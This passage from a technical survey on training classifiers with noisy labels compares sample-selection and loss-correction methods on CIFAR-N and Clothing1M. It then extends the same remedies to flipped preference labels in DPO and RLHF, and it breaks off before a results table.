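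The full method also replaces the ranking by loss with a test based on an added output layer, which predicts a string of binary codes for each picture. Each class has its own string, and the method treats a label as wrong if the errors on the individual codes vary widely. The cut-off is the same for all data sets and does not require knowing the noise rate. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2% at 50% symmetric noise and 84.1% at 80%. The result at 80% noise is nine points below DivideMix, but the network trained almost as fast as an ordinary one and more than twice as fast as Co-teaching.

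Ji and colleagues also added the delay to a one-network version of DivideMix. The delay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise from 73.2% to 79.3%. In the other eight settings, accuracy changed by at most one point in either direction. Confirmation bias therefore seems to harm this method most when correct labels are very scarce.

### Difficult examples and unknown noise rates

A high loss can also mean that a correctly labelled example is unusual. If the network gives the true class of an odd-looking cat a probability of 0.2, the correct label has a loss of 1.6. A wrong label that the network has partly memorised, with a probability of 0.5, has a loss of only 0.7, so it is ranked as more likely to be correct. Selection then removes the cat image, and the network can no longer learn from it.

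How many such examples go depends on the assumed noise rate. Han and colleagues tested Co-teaching on MNIST with rates that were deliberately wrong.

| Assumed rate ÷ true rate | Pair 45% | Symmetric 50% | Symmetric 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 75.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.75 | 77.9 | 82.0 | 96.3 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 91.3 | 97.3 |
| 1.25 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| 1.5 | 69.5 | 79.4 | 99.4 |

Dropping a quarter more examples than the true noise rate implies works better than matching that rate. The ranking is imperfect, so a selection as large as the number of correct labels still contains some wrong ones, and the extra dropping removes many of them. Under heavy noise, dropping half more reduced accuracy to 69.5% and 79.4%, which Han and colleagues attribute to a lack of training data. Those accuracies would also fit networks that could not recognise three and two of the ten digits respectively, because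 every example of those digits had too high a loss to enter training.

### Judging the label and its replacement separately

DivideMix and similar methods use a single number, w, to weight both the recorded label and the network's prediction. When w falls, the prediction gains whatever weight the label loses, even if the prediction is poor. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, argue that the label and the prediction are often wrong together, because the network has learned from the same labels. They looked at CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by people, in which 40.2% of labels are wrong. Among the examples whose labels looked most trustworthy, the proposed replacement matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time.

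The features inside the network show a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, Fan and Li measured the share of mislabelled pictures whose features lay closer to the average for their recorded class than to the average for their true class. In an 18-layer network, this share rose from 29.0% in the first group of layers to 99.7% in the last, but in the small network MobileNetV2 it was only 20.9% in the last group.

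Their method, TRACE, gives the recorded label a score s between 0 and 1. The score combines the loss, the agreement between two networks, and how far the picture keeps the same neighbours from early layers to late ones. The replacement gets a separate score c, which by default is its highest class probability. The two weights are

recorded label: s
replacement: (1 − s) · c

The target is the weighted average of the original label and its replacement. The sum of the two weights, or 0.2 if the sum is smaller, sets the example's influence on training. With s = 0.2 and a replacement of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the original label gets a weight of 0.2 and the replacement gets 0.72, for a sum of 0.92. If the replacement is (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), its weight falls to 0.32 and the sum to 0.52. The older rule would give the replacement a weight of 0.8 in both cases.

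Fan and Li added TRACE to four existing methods. Across ten settings with artificial noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 to 1.2 points. The share of correct replacement labels for doubtful examples rose from 72.9% to 84.7% on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, but only from 59.7% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100N.

On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, TRACE raised the final accuracy of an earlier relabelling method from 74.7% to 76.2%. Only 0.24 points of the gain came from switching from the old complementary weight to a separate score for the replacement label. The score measures only the network's confidence, so a wrong replacement label still scores high when the network is confident in it.

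### Using the history of training

The loss from a single epoch is noisy, so *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps four running averages of the predictions for each example, ordered from old to recent. In epoch t, the most recent average takes a share of 4/(t + 1) from the new prediction, and each older average takes a smaller share from the next more recent one. By epoch 99, the new prediction supplies only 4% of the most recent average.

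The method computes the loss of the recorded label under each average, for two networks that see differently altered copies of the picture. It then sorts the examples into three groups:

- *Clean:* the loss falls at every step from the oldest average to the newest, and the two networks always predict the same class. The example trains with cross-entropy.
- *Boundary:* the loss falls at every step, but the networks sometimes disagree. The example trains with generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7, which limits the effect of a wrong label.
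- *Noisy:* the loss does not fall steadily. The method ignores the label and trains the two networks to agree on the picture.

Keeping the boundary group is meant to avoid discarding difficult examples, and tests that add each group in turn show what the boundary group contributes. The figures are test accuracies in per cent under instance-dependent noise.

| Examples used | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
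|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with recorded labels | 83.5 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 49.1 |
| Clean only | 94.1 | 92.5 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| Clean and noisy | 94.7 | 93.3 | 76.8 | 73.9 |
| All three groups | 96.8 | 96.1 | 80.3 | 78.3 |

Selection alone accounts for between two thirds and seven eighths of the gain here, which is a clearer result than the *DivideMix* experiments can give. The boundary examples add another 2 to 4 points, 1.3 to 2.0 points more than the unlabelled examples add in each setting.

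ChronoSelect's lead over other methods is small. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, it reached 79.7% accuracy, against 76.9% for DivideMix. At 80% noise it was slightly behind, with 58.8% against 59.7%. At 40% asymmetric noise it reached 76.3%, well above DivideMix at 55.6% but only 2.6 points above an extended form of early-learning regularisation.

The loss on a wrong label also falls steadily as the network memorises it, so a steadily falling loss does not prove that a label is correct. The rule works only if the method withholds wrong labels before the network memorises them. Wang and colleagues prove that the four averages settle once the predictions do, but not that the predictions are right.

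### Selection without a noise rate

*CA2C*, by Sheng, Sun and colleagues, does not need the noise rate because it does not sort the examples. After a period of ordinary training, two networks learn different tasks. For each picture, the first network learns from the two classes that the second ranks highest, with most of the weight on the class that has appeared most often in these pairs. The second network learns which classes are wrong by lowering the probability of every class outside the first network's top two. With 100 classes, ruling out 98 is safer than choosing one, because it does harm only if the true class is among those 98.

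Sheng and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 with a seven-layer network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.1 | 4.4 | 27.3 |
| Co-teaching | 43.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 |
| DivideMix | 57.8 | 29.0 | 43.8 |
| CA2C, no exchange between networks | 65.2 | 28.5 | 62.0 |
| CA2C, with exchange | 67.4 | 35.9 | 65.1 |
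| CA2C, complete | 68.6 | 41.0 | 65.6 |

The exchange adds 2 to 7 points, more than it did in DivideMix, perhaps because the two networks learn different tasks and so make less similar mistakes. The complete method also gives more weight to pictures whose candidate classes have been consistent. However, the baselines are weak. Plain training at 20% noise scores 35.1% here and 61.8% in *DivideMix*, which used a larger network.

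On Food-101N, a set of food pictures from the web with about 20% of labels wrong, CA2C reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for DivideMix and 84.5% for plain training. Co-teaching reached only 61.9%, so a selection method can do much worse than plain training on real data.

CA2C still requires choosing settings, including the number of candidate classes and the length of the first phase. The recorded labels are not used directly after that phase, so the method depends on what the networks have learned by then. If they have learned a common error as a pattern, the wrong class will be among the candidates, and later training will not go back to the labels to correct it.

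## Results on errors made by human annotators

Experimenters created most of the label errors discussed so far by flipping correct labels according to a known rule. Errors in data sets used in practice follow no such rule. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which paid crowdworkers labeled, and from Clothing1M, whose labels were taken from the text of shopping sites.

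### How the labels arose

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, relabelled the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original labels count as clean, so researchers can check every new label against them. Each CIFAR-10 picture has labels from three workers, and the data set comes in several versions:

- *Random 1*, *2* and *3* each use one worker's label per picture, and 17% to 18% of the labels are wrong.
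- *Aggregate* uses the majority vote, and about 9% are wrong.
- *Worst* uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three was wrong, which makes about 40% wrong.

No group of annotators would produce the Worst version, because its makers used the clean labels to pick out the errors. CIFAR-100N has one label per picture, with no such selection, and about 40% of its labels are wrong.

The versions of CIFAR-10N also show that errors cluster on certain pictures. Suppose three workers each mislabelled 17.7% of the pictures independently and spread their errors evenly over the other nine classes. A majority vote, with three-way ties broken at random, would be wrong for about 6% of pictures. The actual figure is 9%, so workers evidently tend to mislabel the same pictures and often choose the same wrong class. Confusable classes such as cat and dog explain part of this, but the chance of an error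 also depends on the individual picture.

Artificial instance-dependent noise only roughly imitates the errors human annotators make. Li and Zhu describe one method that trains a network on clean labels and uses its prediction errors to decide which labels to change. They object that this simulates the mistakes of networks rather than those of people.

A rule, rather than human annotators, labelled the million training pictures in Clothing1M by copying a garment name from the surrounding text, so the errors come from sellers' wording as well as from the rule. Some of the 14 classes also overlap, since a sweater is usually knitwear and chiffon is a fabric used for dresses and shirts. The noise rate of 38.5% is an estimate because only a small part of the data has hand-checked labels.

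### Accuracy on Clothing1M

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The smoothing figures come from *To Smooth or Not?*, the backward correction figure and the last two rows from Patrini and colleagues, and the rest from Feng and colleagues.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.03 |
| Backward correction | 69.13 |
| Forward correction | 69.84 |
| Forward correction with T-revision | 71.01 |
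| Mixup | 71.29 |
| Forward correction with Dual T | 71.49 |
| Forward correction with pretraining and mixup | 72.24 |
| Label smoothing, best rate | 73.44 |
| Negative label smoothing, best rate | 74.24 |
| DivideMix | 74.76 |
| Cross-entropy on the 50,000 hand-checked pictures only | 75.19 |
| Forward correction, then training on the hand-checked pictures | 80.38 |

The middle of this ranking is uncertain because the training set-ups differed. Patrini and colleagues trained a 50-layer network for 10 epochs, starting from weights trained on ImageNet. Feng and colleagues trained the same kind of network for 150 epochs, but their figure for forward correction matches that of Patrini and colleagues to two decimal places, so they probably copied it. *To Smooth or Not?* takes its baselines from a public leaderboard, which lists cross-entropy at 68.94%, the same figure that Patrini and colleagues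 reported. Some of smoothing's 4.5-point lead over cross-entropy may therefore come from other differences in training.

The comparison between cross-entropy and forward correction is cleaner because Patrini and colleagues ran both, and forward correction gained 0.9 points over cross-entropy. A poor anchor-point estimate can't explain the small gain, since they calculated T by comparing the hand-checked labels with the original noisy labels of the same pictures. Feng and colleagues' combination of forward correction, pretraining and mixup was also only about one point ahead of mixup alone.

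Training on about 50,000 clean labels gave better results than training on a million noisy ones with any remedy in the table. Training first on the million noisy pictures with forward correction and then on the clean ones scored 5.2 points higher than training on the clean ones alone. Patrini and colleagues did not have time to try the same two steps without the correction, so we can't tell from their result how much of the gain came from it.

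### Accuracy on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

The leaderboard figures and smoothing results in the next table come from *To Smooth or Not?*, and the last three rows come from *Label Noise*. ProMix is a 2023 method that, like DivideMix, combines selection with semi-supervised learning.

| Method | Aggregate, 9% wrong | Random 1, 17% wrong | Worst, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
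| Cross-entropy | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| Backward correction | 88.1 | 87.1 | 77.6 | 57.1 |
| Forward correction | 88.2 | 86.9 | 79.8 | 57.0 |
| Label smoothing, best rate | 91.6 | 89.8 | 82.8 | 55.8 |
| Negative smoothing, best rate | 92.0 | 90.3 | 83.0 | 58.6 |
| DivideMix | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| ProMix | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 98.7 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 83.2 |

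Subtracting the accuracy of cross-entropy from that of each method in each setting, at a noise rate of about 40%, helps show how far the gains shrink. The figures for symmetric noise come from a separate comparison in *To Smooth or Not?*.

| Gain over cross-entropy, in points | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10N, Worst | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100N | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | 2.3 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
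| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Negative smoothing | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the gains from all three methods fall by more than two thirds when human errors replace symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, forward correction helps about as much with human errors as with symmetric noise. Smoothing appears to help more with human errors, but its CIFAR-10 baseline comes from someone else's training run.

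DivideMix shows a similar split between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With half the labels redrawn, it gained 15 points over plain training on CIFAR-10 and 28 on CIFAR-100, with each method measured at its best epoch. On human labels, it gained 15 points on the Worst version of CIFAR-10N and 16 on CIFAR-100N. People confuse many of CIFAR-100's hundred classes, and networks learn such common confusions as patterns. This explanation fits the difficulty Fan and Li had, described earlier, in finding correct replacement labels for CIFAR-100N.

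No gain on these data sets is comparable to the 27 and 51 points that Patrini and colleagues reported for forward correction under heavy artificial noise.

### Why a single noise matrix falls short

A single T describes only the average error rate of each class. In the earlier example of the medical archive, doctors miss 30% of cases and never report a false one. Suppose half the scans of diseased patients are sharp and half are blurred, and doctors miss none of the cases on sharp scans but 60% on blurred ones. The average is still 30%, so T is unchanged.

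As calculated earlier, correcting with this T amounts to predicting "disease" when the noisy probability exceeds 0.35. If the clean probability is p, the noisy probability is p on a sharp scan and 0.4p on a blurred one. The table gives the clean probability at which the classifier starts to predict disease.

| Scans | No correction | Correction with the average T | Correct boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
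| Sharp | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Blurred | Never | 0.875 | 0.50 |

The correction helps on blurred scans, where the uncorrected classifier never detects the disease, but it corrects too little. On sharp scans it introduces a new error, because it adjusts for missed cases that do not exist.

Anchor points would make things worse here. The network assigns its highest probability of the label "disease" to a sharp scan, and sharp scans have no label errors, so the method would estimate a miss rate of zero and leave the loss unchanged. In general, people are likely to label the clearest examples of a class most accurately, so an estimate based on those examples understates the noise.

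A separate matrix T(x) for each input would remove the mismatch, but it cannot be identified from noisy labels alone. It would not prevent memorisation either, because Feng and colleagues' proof of the collapse of forward correction covers instance-dependent matrices as well as a single T.

### One error rate per example

Estimating fewer quantities for each input makes the problem more manageable. *Resurfacing the Instance-Only Dependent Label Noise Model Through Loss Correction* (Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand, 2026) assumes two classes and an error probability, e(x), that depends on the input but not on its true class. Each example then needs only this one number instead of a matrix.

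If both error rates in the two-class backward correction equal e, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) · loss for the recorded label − e · loss for the other label] / (1 − 2e)

An example with an error rate e of 5% gets weights of 1.06 and −0.06, so its loss hardly changes. At 30% the weights are 1.75 and −0.75, and at 45% they are 5.5 and −4.5. Small mistakes in estimating e therefore matter most for examples with error rates close to 50%.

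Aydın and colleagues show that minimising an instance-aware corrected loss on noisy labels leads to the best classifier for clean labels. The uncorrected loss must be one, such as cross-entropy, whose minimum gives the best class predictions. They offer several ways to estimate the noise rates that need few resources, and report that the method generalised well on images, audio and tables, with both neural networks and gradient-boosted machines.

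The assumption does not hold for the medical archive, where only diseased scans have wrong labels. Even under this assumption, a noisy probability of 0.6 could still come from an input that is certainly positive but mislabeled 40% of the time, or from an ambiguous input with no label errors, so estimating e(x) requires a further assumption.

Where the assumption does hold and every rate is below 50%, the noise never changes the most probable class. With unlimited data and a flexible model, plain training would make the same predictions as training with the correction. Any gain in accuracy from this correction must therefore come from its effect when the data or the model is limited.

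### Common and rare examples

Some label errors also do more damage than others. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* considers an input that appears several times in the training data, each time with its own noisy label. In practice, the appearances are very similar pictures, not exact copies. The paper assumes that a network that memorises the labels predicts each class as often as it was recorded for that input, so if one label in three is wrong, a third of the predictions are wrong too.

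The harm from memorising an input's wrong labels is the input's expected share of future inputs multiplied by the probability of a wrong prediction. For common inputs, the paper proves a lower limit on this harm that grows roughly with l²/n² times the input's noise rate. Errors on common inputs therefore reduce overall accuracy more, but they are also easier to repair because the correct label is usually in the majority.

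Suppose there are two classes and 20% of labels are wrong. The probability that most of an input's labels are wrong is then 10% if the input appears three times, 6% if it appears five times, and 0.04% if it appears 25 times. At a 40% error rate, the probability for three appearances is 35%. Rare inputs may also be harder to recognise.

Forward correction moves the prediction further towards the majority label, while smoothing moves it back towards an even split. The next table shows the probability of a wrong prediction for an input with three labels when T has 20% symmetric noise and r = 0.3.

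| Labels | Memorised as recorded | Forward correction | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| One right, two wrong | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Label smoothing therefore limits the damage in the bad case but worsens results in the good one, while loss correction does the opposite. The paper concludes that common and rare examples need different treatment.

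As in the single-label case, these differences disappear if the network always outputs its most probable class. The analysis also treats each input separately, whereas a real network can learn about a rare picture from other pictures in the same class.

### A simple classifier on frozen features

The best results on five of the six sets of human labels compared in *Label Noise* came from a method that does nothing to counter noise. Zhu and colleagues took features from DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, and fitted a logistic regression to the noisy labels without training the network further. This reached 98.7% on the Aggregate version and 83.2% on CIFAR-100N, where it beat ProMix by more than nine points. ProMix was better only on the Worst version, by 0.6 points.

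The theory behind the method builds on the ratio of noisy to clean gaps described at the start. For each class, the gap is how far its probability falls below that of the most probable class, and the ratio is the gap with noise divided by the gap without it. The smallest ratio across classes is the relative signal strength. If the clean probabilities are (0, 1, 0) and the noisy ones are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. The strength is zero wherever noise has changed the most probable class.

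As explained at the start, noise is guaranteed to leave the most probable class unchanged, whatever the clean probabilities, only if it is symmetric at each input and below the tipping point. Human errors don't meet this condition everywhere, but they may come close. Zhu and colleagues estimated the clean and noisy class probabilities with two linear classifiers, one trained on each set of labels. They estimated that, even on the Worst version, noise changed the most probable class for only about 4% of inputs.

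If noise leaves no signal on a share s of the inputs, no method that learns only from noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below (1 − 1/K)s. Ignoring the noise gives an excess error of at most s, plus a term that shrinks with more data. With ten classes and s = 4%, the two limits are 3.6% and 4%. A remedy can do better if it uses further information, such as the correct T. The bound assumes a fairly simple set of classifiers, so the method does not train the whole network.

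The comparison with ProMix and DivideMix tests the features as much as the treatment of noise, because DINOv2 was trained on a very large collection of other images. Zhu and colleagues also tried features from smaller networks, including one trained without labels on CIFAR-10 itself. Accuracy again stayed nearly flat as the noise increased, but it was lower, and how much lower depended on the quality of the features. A linear classifier on raw pixels was just as stable but far less accurate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs more extensive testing.

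Training only a linear classifier on frozen features did poorly in later experiments on Clothing1M. Feng and colleagues trained one with mixup and forward correction, and it reached only 61.85% accuracy, seven points below ordinary training of the whole network and ten below the version of their method that also trained the features. General-purpose features are evidently not enough to tell similar garments apart.

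A linear classifier on frozen features can also overfit if its settings are poorly tuned, as Wang and Zhang's experiments, described earlier, showed.

### Choosing settings without clean labels

Every remedy has settings to choose, such as a smoothing rate or the number of epochs, and a practitioner may have only noisy labels to choose them with. This works for symmetric noise below the tipping point, which, as described earlier, shrinks differences in accuracy without reversing them. If a classifier has clean accuracy A, its right answers match the recorded label with probability 1 − ε and its wrong ones with probability ε/(K − 1), so

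noisy accuracy = (1 − Kε/(K − 1)) · A + ε/(K − 1)

Human errors can make validation on noisy labels rank classifiers in the wrong order. On the blurred scans of diseased patients, a classifier that always answers "healthy" matches 60% of the labels and one that always finds the disease matches 40%, so noisy validation would select the first, even though it is wrong on every one of these scans.

Uneven label noise can rank a worse classifier above a better one, even if it never changes the most probable class. Suppose half of a two-class data set has perfect labels and the other half has 40% of its labels flipped at random. One classifier is wrong on 2% of all inputs, all in the clean half, which lowers its accuracy on the noisy labels by 2 points. Another is wrong on 6% of all inputs, all in the noisy half. Each mistake there lowers accuracy on the noisy labels by only a fifth as much, so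 the second classifier loses 1.2 points and ranks first.

Patrini and colleagues instead validated with the corrected loss on held-out noisy labels. For backward correction, this ranks classifiers in the same order as the loss on clean labels would, if T is correct. With human errors, T is again only an average. For the frozen features, Zhu and colleagues used ordinary cross-validation on the noisy labels, which seems to have worked on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. They note that the code for many methods on the public leaderboard contains fixed settings instead.

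Choosing settings by their accuracy on clean test data makes a method look better than it would be in use. The smoothing figures above are for the best rate, and *To Smooth or Not?* compares ten rates in its main CIFAR experiments. If ten rates were equally good and each measured accuracy varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best would appear about 1.5 points better than average. Negative smoothing leads positive smoothing by 0.2 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10N and by 0.8 on Clothing1M, so selection alone could explain these leads.

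Reporting each method's best epoch favours whichever method would otherwise memorise most. With half the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn, DivideMix leads plain training by 15 points at their best epochs and by 37 at the end of training. The 15-point lead is the fair comparison if a practitioner can tell when to stop training; otherwise, the 37-point lead is.

Clothing1M has a separate hand-checked validation set, so researchers can choose settings without looking at the test set. Results obtained that way still depend on clean labels, and anyone with that many clean labels could also train on them or use them to estimate T.

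## Flipped preference labels in language model training

After a language model's basic training, developers tune it on human preferences. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. The older way to use these pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model to predict the choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If an annotator mistakenly marks the worse answer as better, the pair is flipped. A flipped pair is a wrong label in a two-class problem, so the remedies developed for classifiers apply almost unchanged.

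### Direct preference optimisation as a two-class loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. Let y₁ be the answer recorded as better and y₂ the other one. The margin of the pair is

m = β · [log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]

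where π is an answer's probability under the model, π_ref is its probability under the reference, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that y₁ is better is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The loss is −log p. This is cross-entropy with two classes, which are the two possible orders of the pair.

Flipped labels do harm here even if they leave the better answer ahead, because the size of the margin determines how far training moves the model towards that answer. Suppose people truly prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. The best margin is then log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of A against B by 9. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the recorded preference drops to 74%, the best margin to 1.05 and the multiplier to 2.8.

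### Conservative and robust DPO

Let e be the flip rate, the same for every pair. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses the loss

(1 − e) · loss for the recorded order + e · loss for the reverse order

This is label smoothing at a rate of r = 2e, because smoothing spreads r evenly over the two classes and so returns half of it to the recorded class.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a different loss, robust DPO:

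[(1 − e) · loss for the recorded order − e · loss for the reverse order] / (1 − 2e)

This loss is the two-class backward correction from 2013 with the same error rate for both classes, so its average over the label flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

At e = 0.2, conservative DPO gives the recorded order a weight of 0.8 and the reversed order a weight of 0.2, while robust DPO gives them weights of 1.33 and −0.33. The table shows how strongly a label pulls the model towards the recorded order under these weights, leaving out the common factor β.

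| Probability of the recorded order | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 |

Conservative DPO subtracts the flip rate e from DPO's pull towards the labelled winner in each pair, and robust DPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to it. Robust DPO therefore pulls harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but correctly labelled pairs outnumber them, so the average pull is in the right direction. Suppose every pair has a clear winner and 20% of the labels are flipped. If the model cannot memorise individual pairs, plain DPO settles at a probability of 0.8 for the better answer and conservative DPO at 0.68. Robust DPO keeps moving towards 1, as DPO would on clean labels.

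Like other backward corrections, robust DPO has a loss with no lower bound. Its estimates also get noisier as the model becomes more confident. Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected loss on a pair a standard deviation of 0.67 times the margin when 20% of labels are flipped, and 2.4 times the margin when 40% are.

Forward correction is also possible. Chowdhury and colleagues write down its loss, −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)], but reject it because its average differs from the clean loss, and they did not include it in their experiments. However, its average is smallest at the correct preference probability, which is all that forward correction is designed to ensure.

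Papers do not use the name "rDPO" consistently. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, credit rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues but print the formula for conservative DPO, which has a plus sign where rDPO has a minus sign and leaves out rDPO's division. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, credit their rDPO baseline to a paper on response length, so it may be a third method. Results reported for rDPO are evidence about backward correction only if they were obtained with Chowdhury and colleagues' formula.

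### The theory and experiments of 2024

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error in the parameters learned by robust DPO is at most proportional to

1/(1 − 2e) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Reaching the same guarantee as on clean data therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, which is about 2.8 times at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%. The result is for models whose scores are linear in fixed features. For neural networks, the bound contains an extra term that more data does not remove. The proof also assumes a known flip rate and a starting model whose answers cover the whole feature space.

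In their main experiment, the model had to complete IMDb film reviews so that they were positive. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 of them, with 40% of the labels flipped. The table gives the average reward after training. In the second row, the corrections apply to the reward model in RLHF.

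| Training | Plain, clean labels | Plain, 40% flipped | Smoothed | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| RLHF | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Backward correction recovered all of the lost performance in DPO and most of it in RLHF. It did better here than it usually does on images, possibly because training was short. Training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data, which left little time to memorise individual labels.

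Smoothing made DPO worse, perhaps because it moves the settling point too close to 0.5. At 40% flips, plain DPO settles at a probability of 0.6 for the better answer and conservative DPO at 0.52, so conservative DPO barely pushes the model away from the reference. Smoothing helped when there was a separate reward model, because the second stage can still push the language model towards the highest-scoring answers even if the differences between scores are small.

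The second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The dataset's flip rate is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of e for robust DPO and found that 0.1 worked best. They measured how much each method raised the starting model's win rate against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
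|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

Robust DPO had an advantage in this comparison because the value of e was chosen for it and then also used for conservative DPO. The models are also small by current standards.

### Later tests of smoothing

Smoothing may help a little when fewer labels are flipped. Sun and colleagues flipped 10% and 20% of the labels for Mistral-7B and trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Plain SimPO averaged 24.9 points over three benchmark scores with 10% flipped and 23.1 with 20%. Their rSimPO, which is SimPO with smoothing if the code follows the printed formula, averaged 25.9 and 24.1. These one-point gains are within the benchmarks' sampling error. Plain SimPO scored 26.9 without added flips, so flipping 20% of the labels lowered its average by only 3.8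 points.

On data without added flips, smoothing does harm more often than it helps. Cho and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs built from automatic ratings. They compared answers from conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, with answers from plain DPO on seven sets of prompts. Conservative DPO lost 18 of the 21 comparisons, with an average win rate of 46%.

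*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports much larger losses from conservative DPO, but it does not test flipped labels. A language model, PaLM 2-L, gave each pair of answers a soft label, such as a 70% chance that the first is better. Conservative DPO used this probability as the weight on the first answer, while plain DPO rounded it to a single winner. On plans for everyday tasks, where many ratings were near the middle of the range from 50% to 100%, plain DPO beat GPT-4's plans 66.2% of the time and conservative DPO only 35.7%. On the original Anthropic pairs about helpfulness, where most ratings were close to 50% or 100%, the two methods performed almost equally well.

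The study's explanation is a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing text. Conservative DPO was on average the best at predicting which answer the rater preferred. But it stops raising the model's probability once that matches the soft label, and lowers it if it goes higher. The model therefore stays closer to the mix of answers in the data, and its most likely answer may be mediocre. The study's own method multiplies the margin by 2s − 1, where s is the soft label, so a pair rated 50% has no effect. Its plans beat GPT-4's 72.4% of the time. PaLM 2-L supplied both the training labels and these judgments, so a method that fits its preferences has an advantage.

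### Judging each pair separately

A fixed e treats a doubtful pair like an obvious one. RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues published in 2026, reweights the two orders of each pair. As Cho and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how likely each label is to be right with a form of expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden facts and refitting the model. With a fixed flip rate, the textbook version of this estimate is

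w = (1 − e)p / [(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

The recorded order gets weight w and the reverse order gets 1 − w. If e = 0.2 and the model gives the recorded order a probability of 0.1, w is 0.31 and the pull towards the recorded order falls from 0.90 to 0.21. Forward correction produces the same softened target, so in its simplest form this reweighting slows the memorisation of a flipped label but does not prevent it.

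ROPO, an earlier method by Liang and colleagues, is the counterpart, for preference training, of the noise-tolerant losses. Its loss is a small fraction of the DPO loss plus a multiple of the mean absolute error, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. ROPO also filters out suspect pairs. With the settings in the soft-label study, a label with p = 0.1 has a pull of 0.27.

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues released in August 2026, can reverse a label or treat the pair as undecided. For each pair it takes these steps:

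1. Subtract the running average of the margins from the pair's margin and divide by their running standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. Compute a score of z/0.55 for keeping the label, −z/0.55 for reversing it and −|z|/1.15 for a tie. Add a fixed constant to each, and turn the three scores into weights with a softmax.
3. Use these weights to mix the DPO loss for the recorded order, the DPO loss for the reverse order, and a penalty that grows with the size of the margin in either direction.
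4. Blend the mixture with plain DPO, giving it more influence when one of the three weights dominates. Use plain DPO alone for the first 7% of training.

With equal constants, a pair whose margin is one standard deviation below the average gets a weight of 0.91 for reversing the label, 0.06 for a tie and 0.02 for keeping the label. Because the method compares the margin with the average and not with zero, it can reverse a label even when the model gives the response labelled as preferred the higher score.

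The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on two preference datasets with randomly flipped labels. Each figure is a win rate against plain DPO trained on the same flipped data, averaged over three sets of prompts. A win rate of 50% means no gain over plain DPO.

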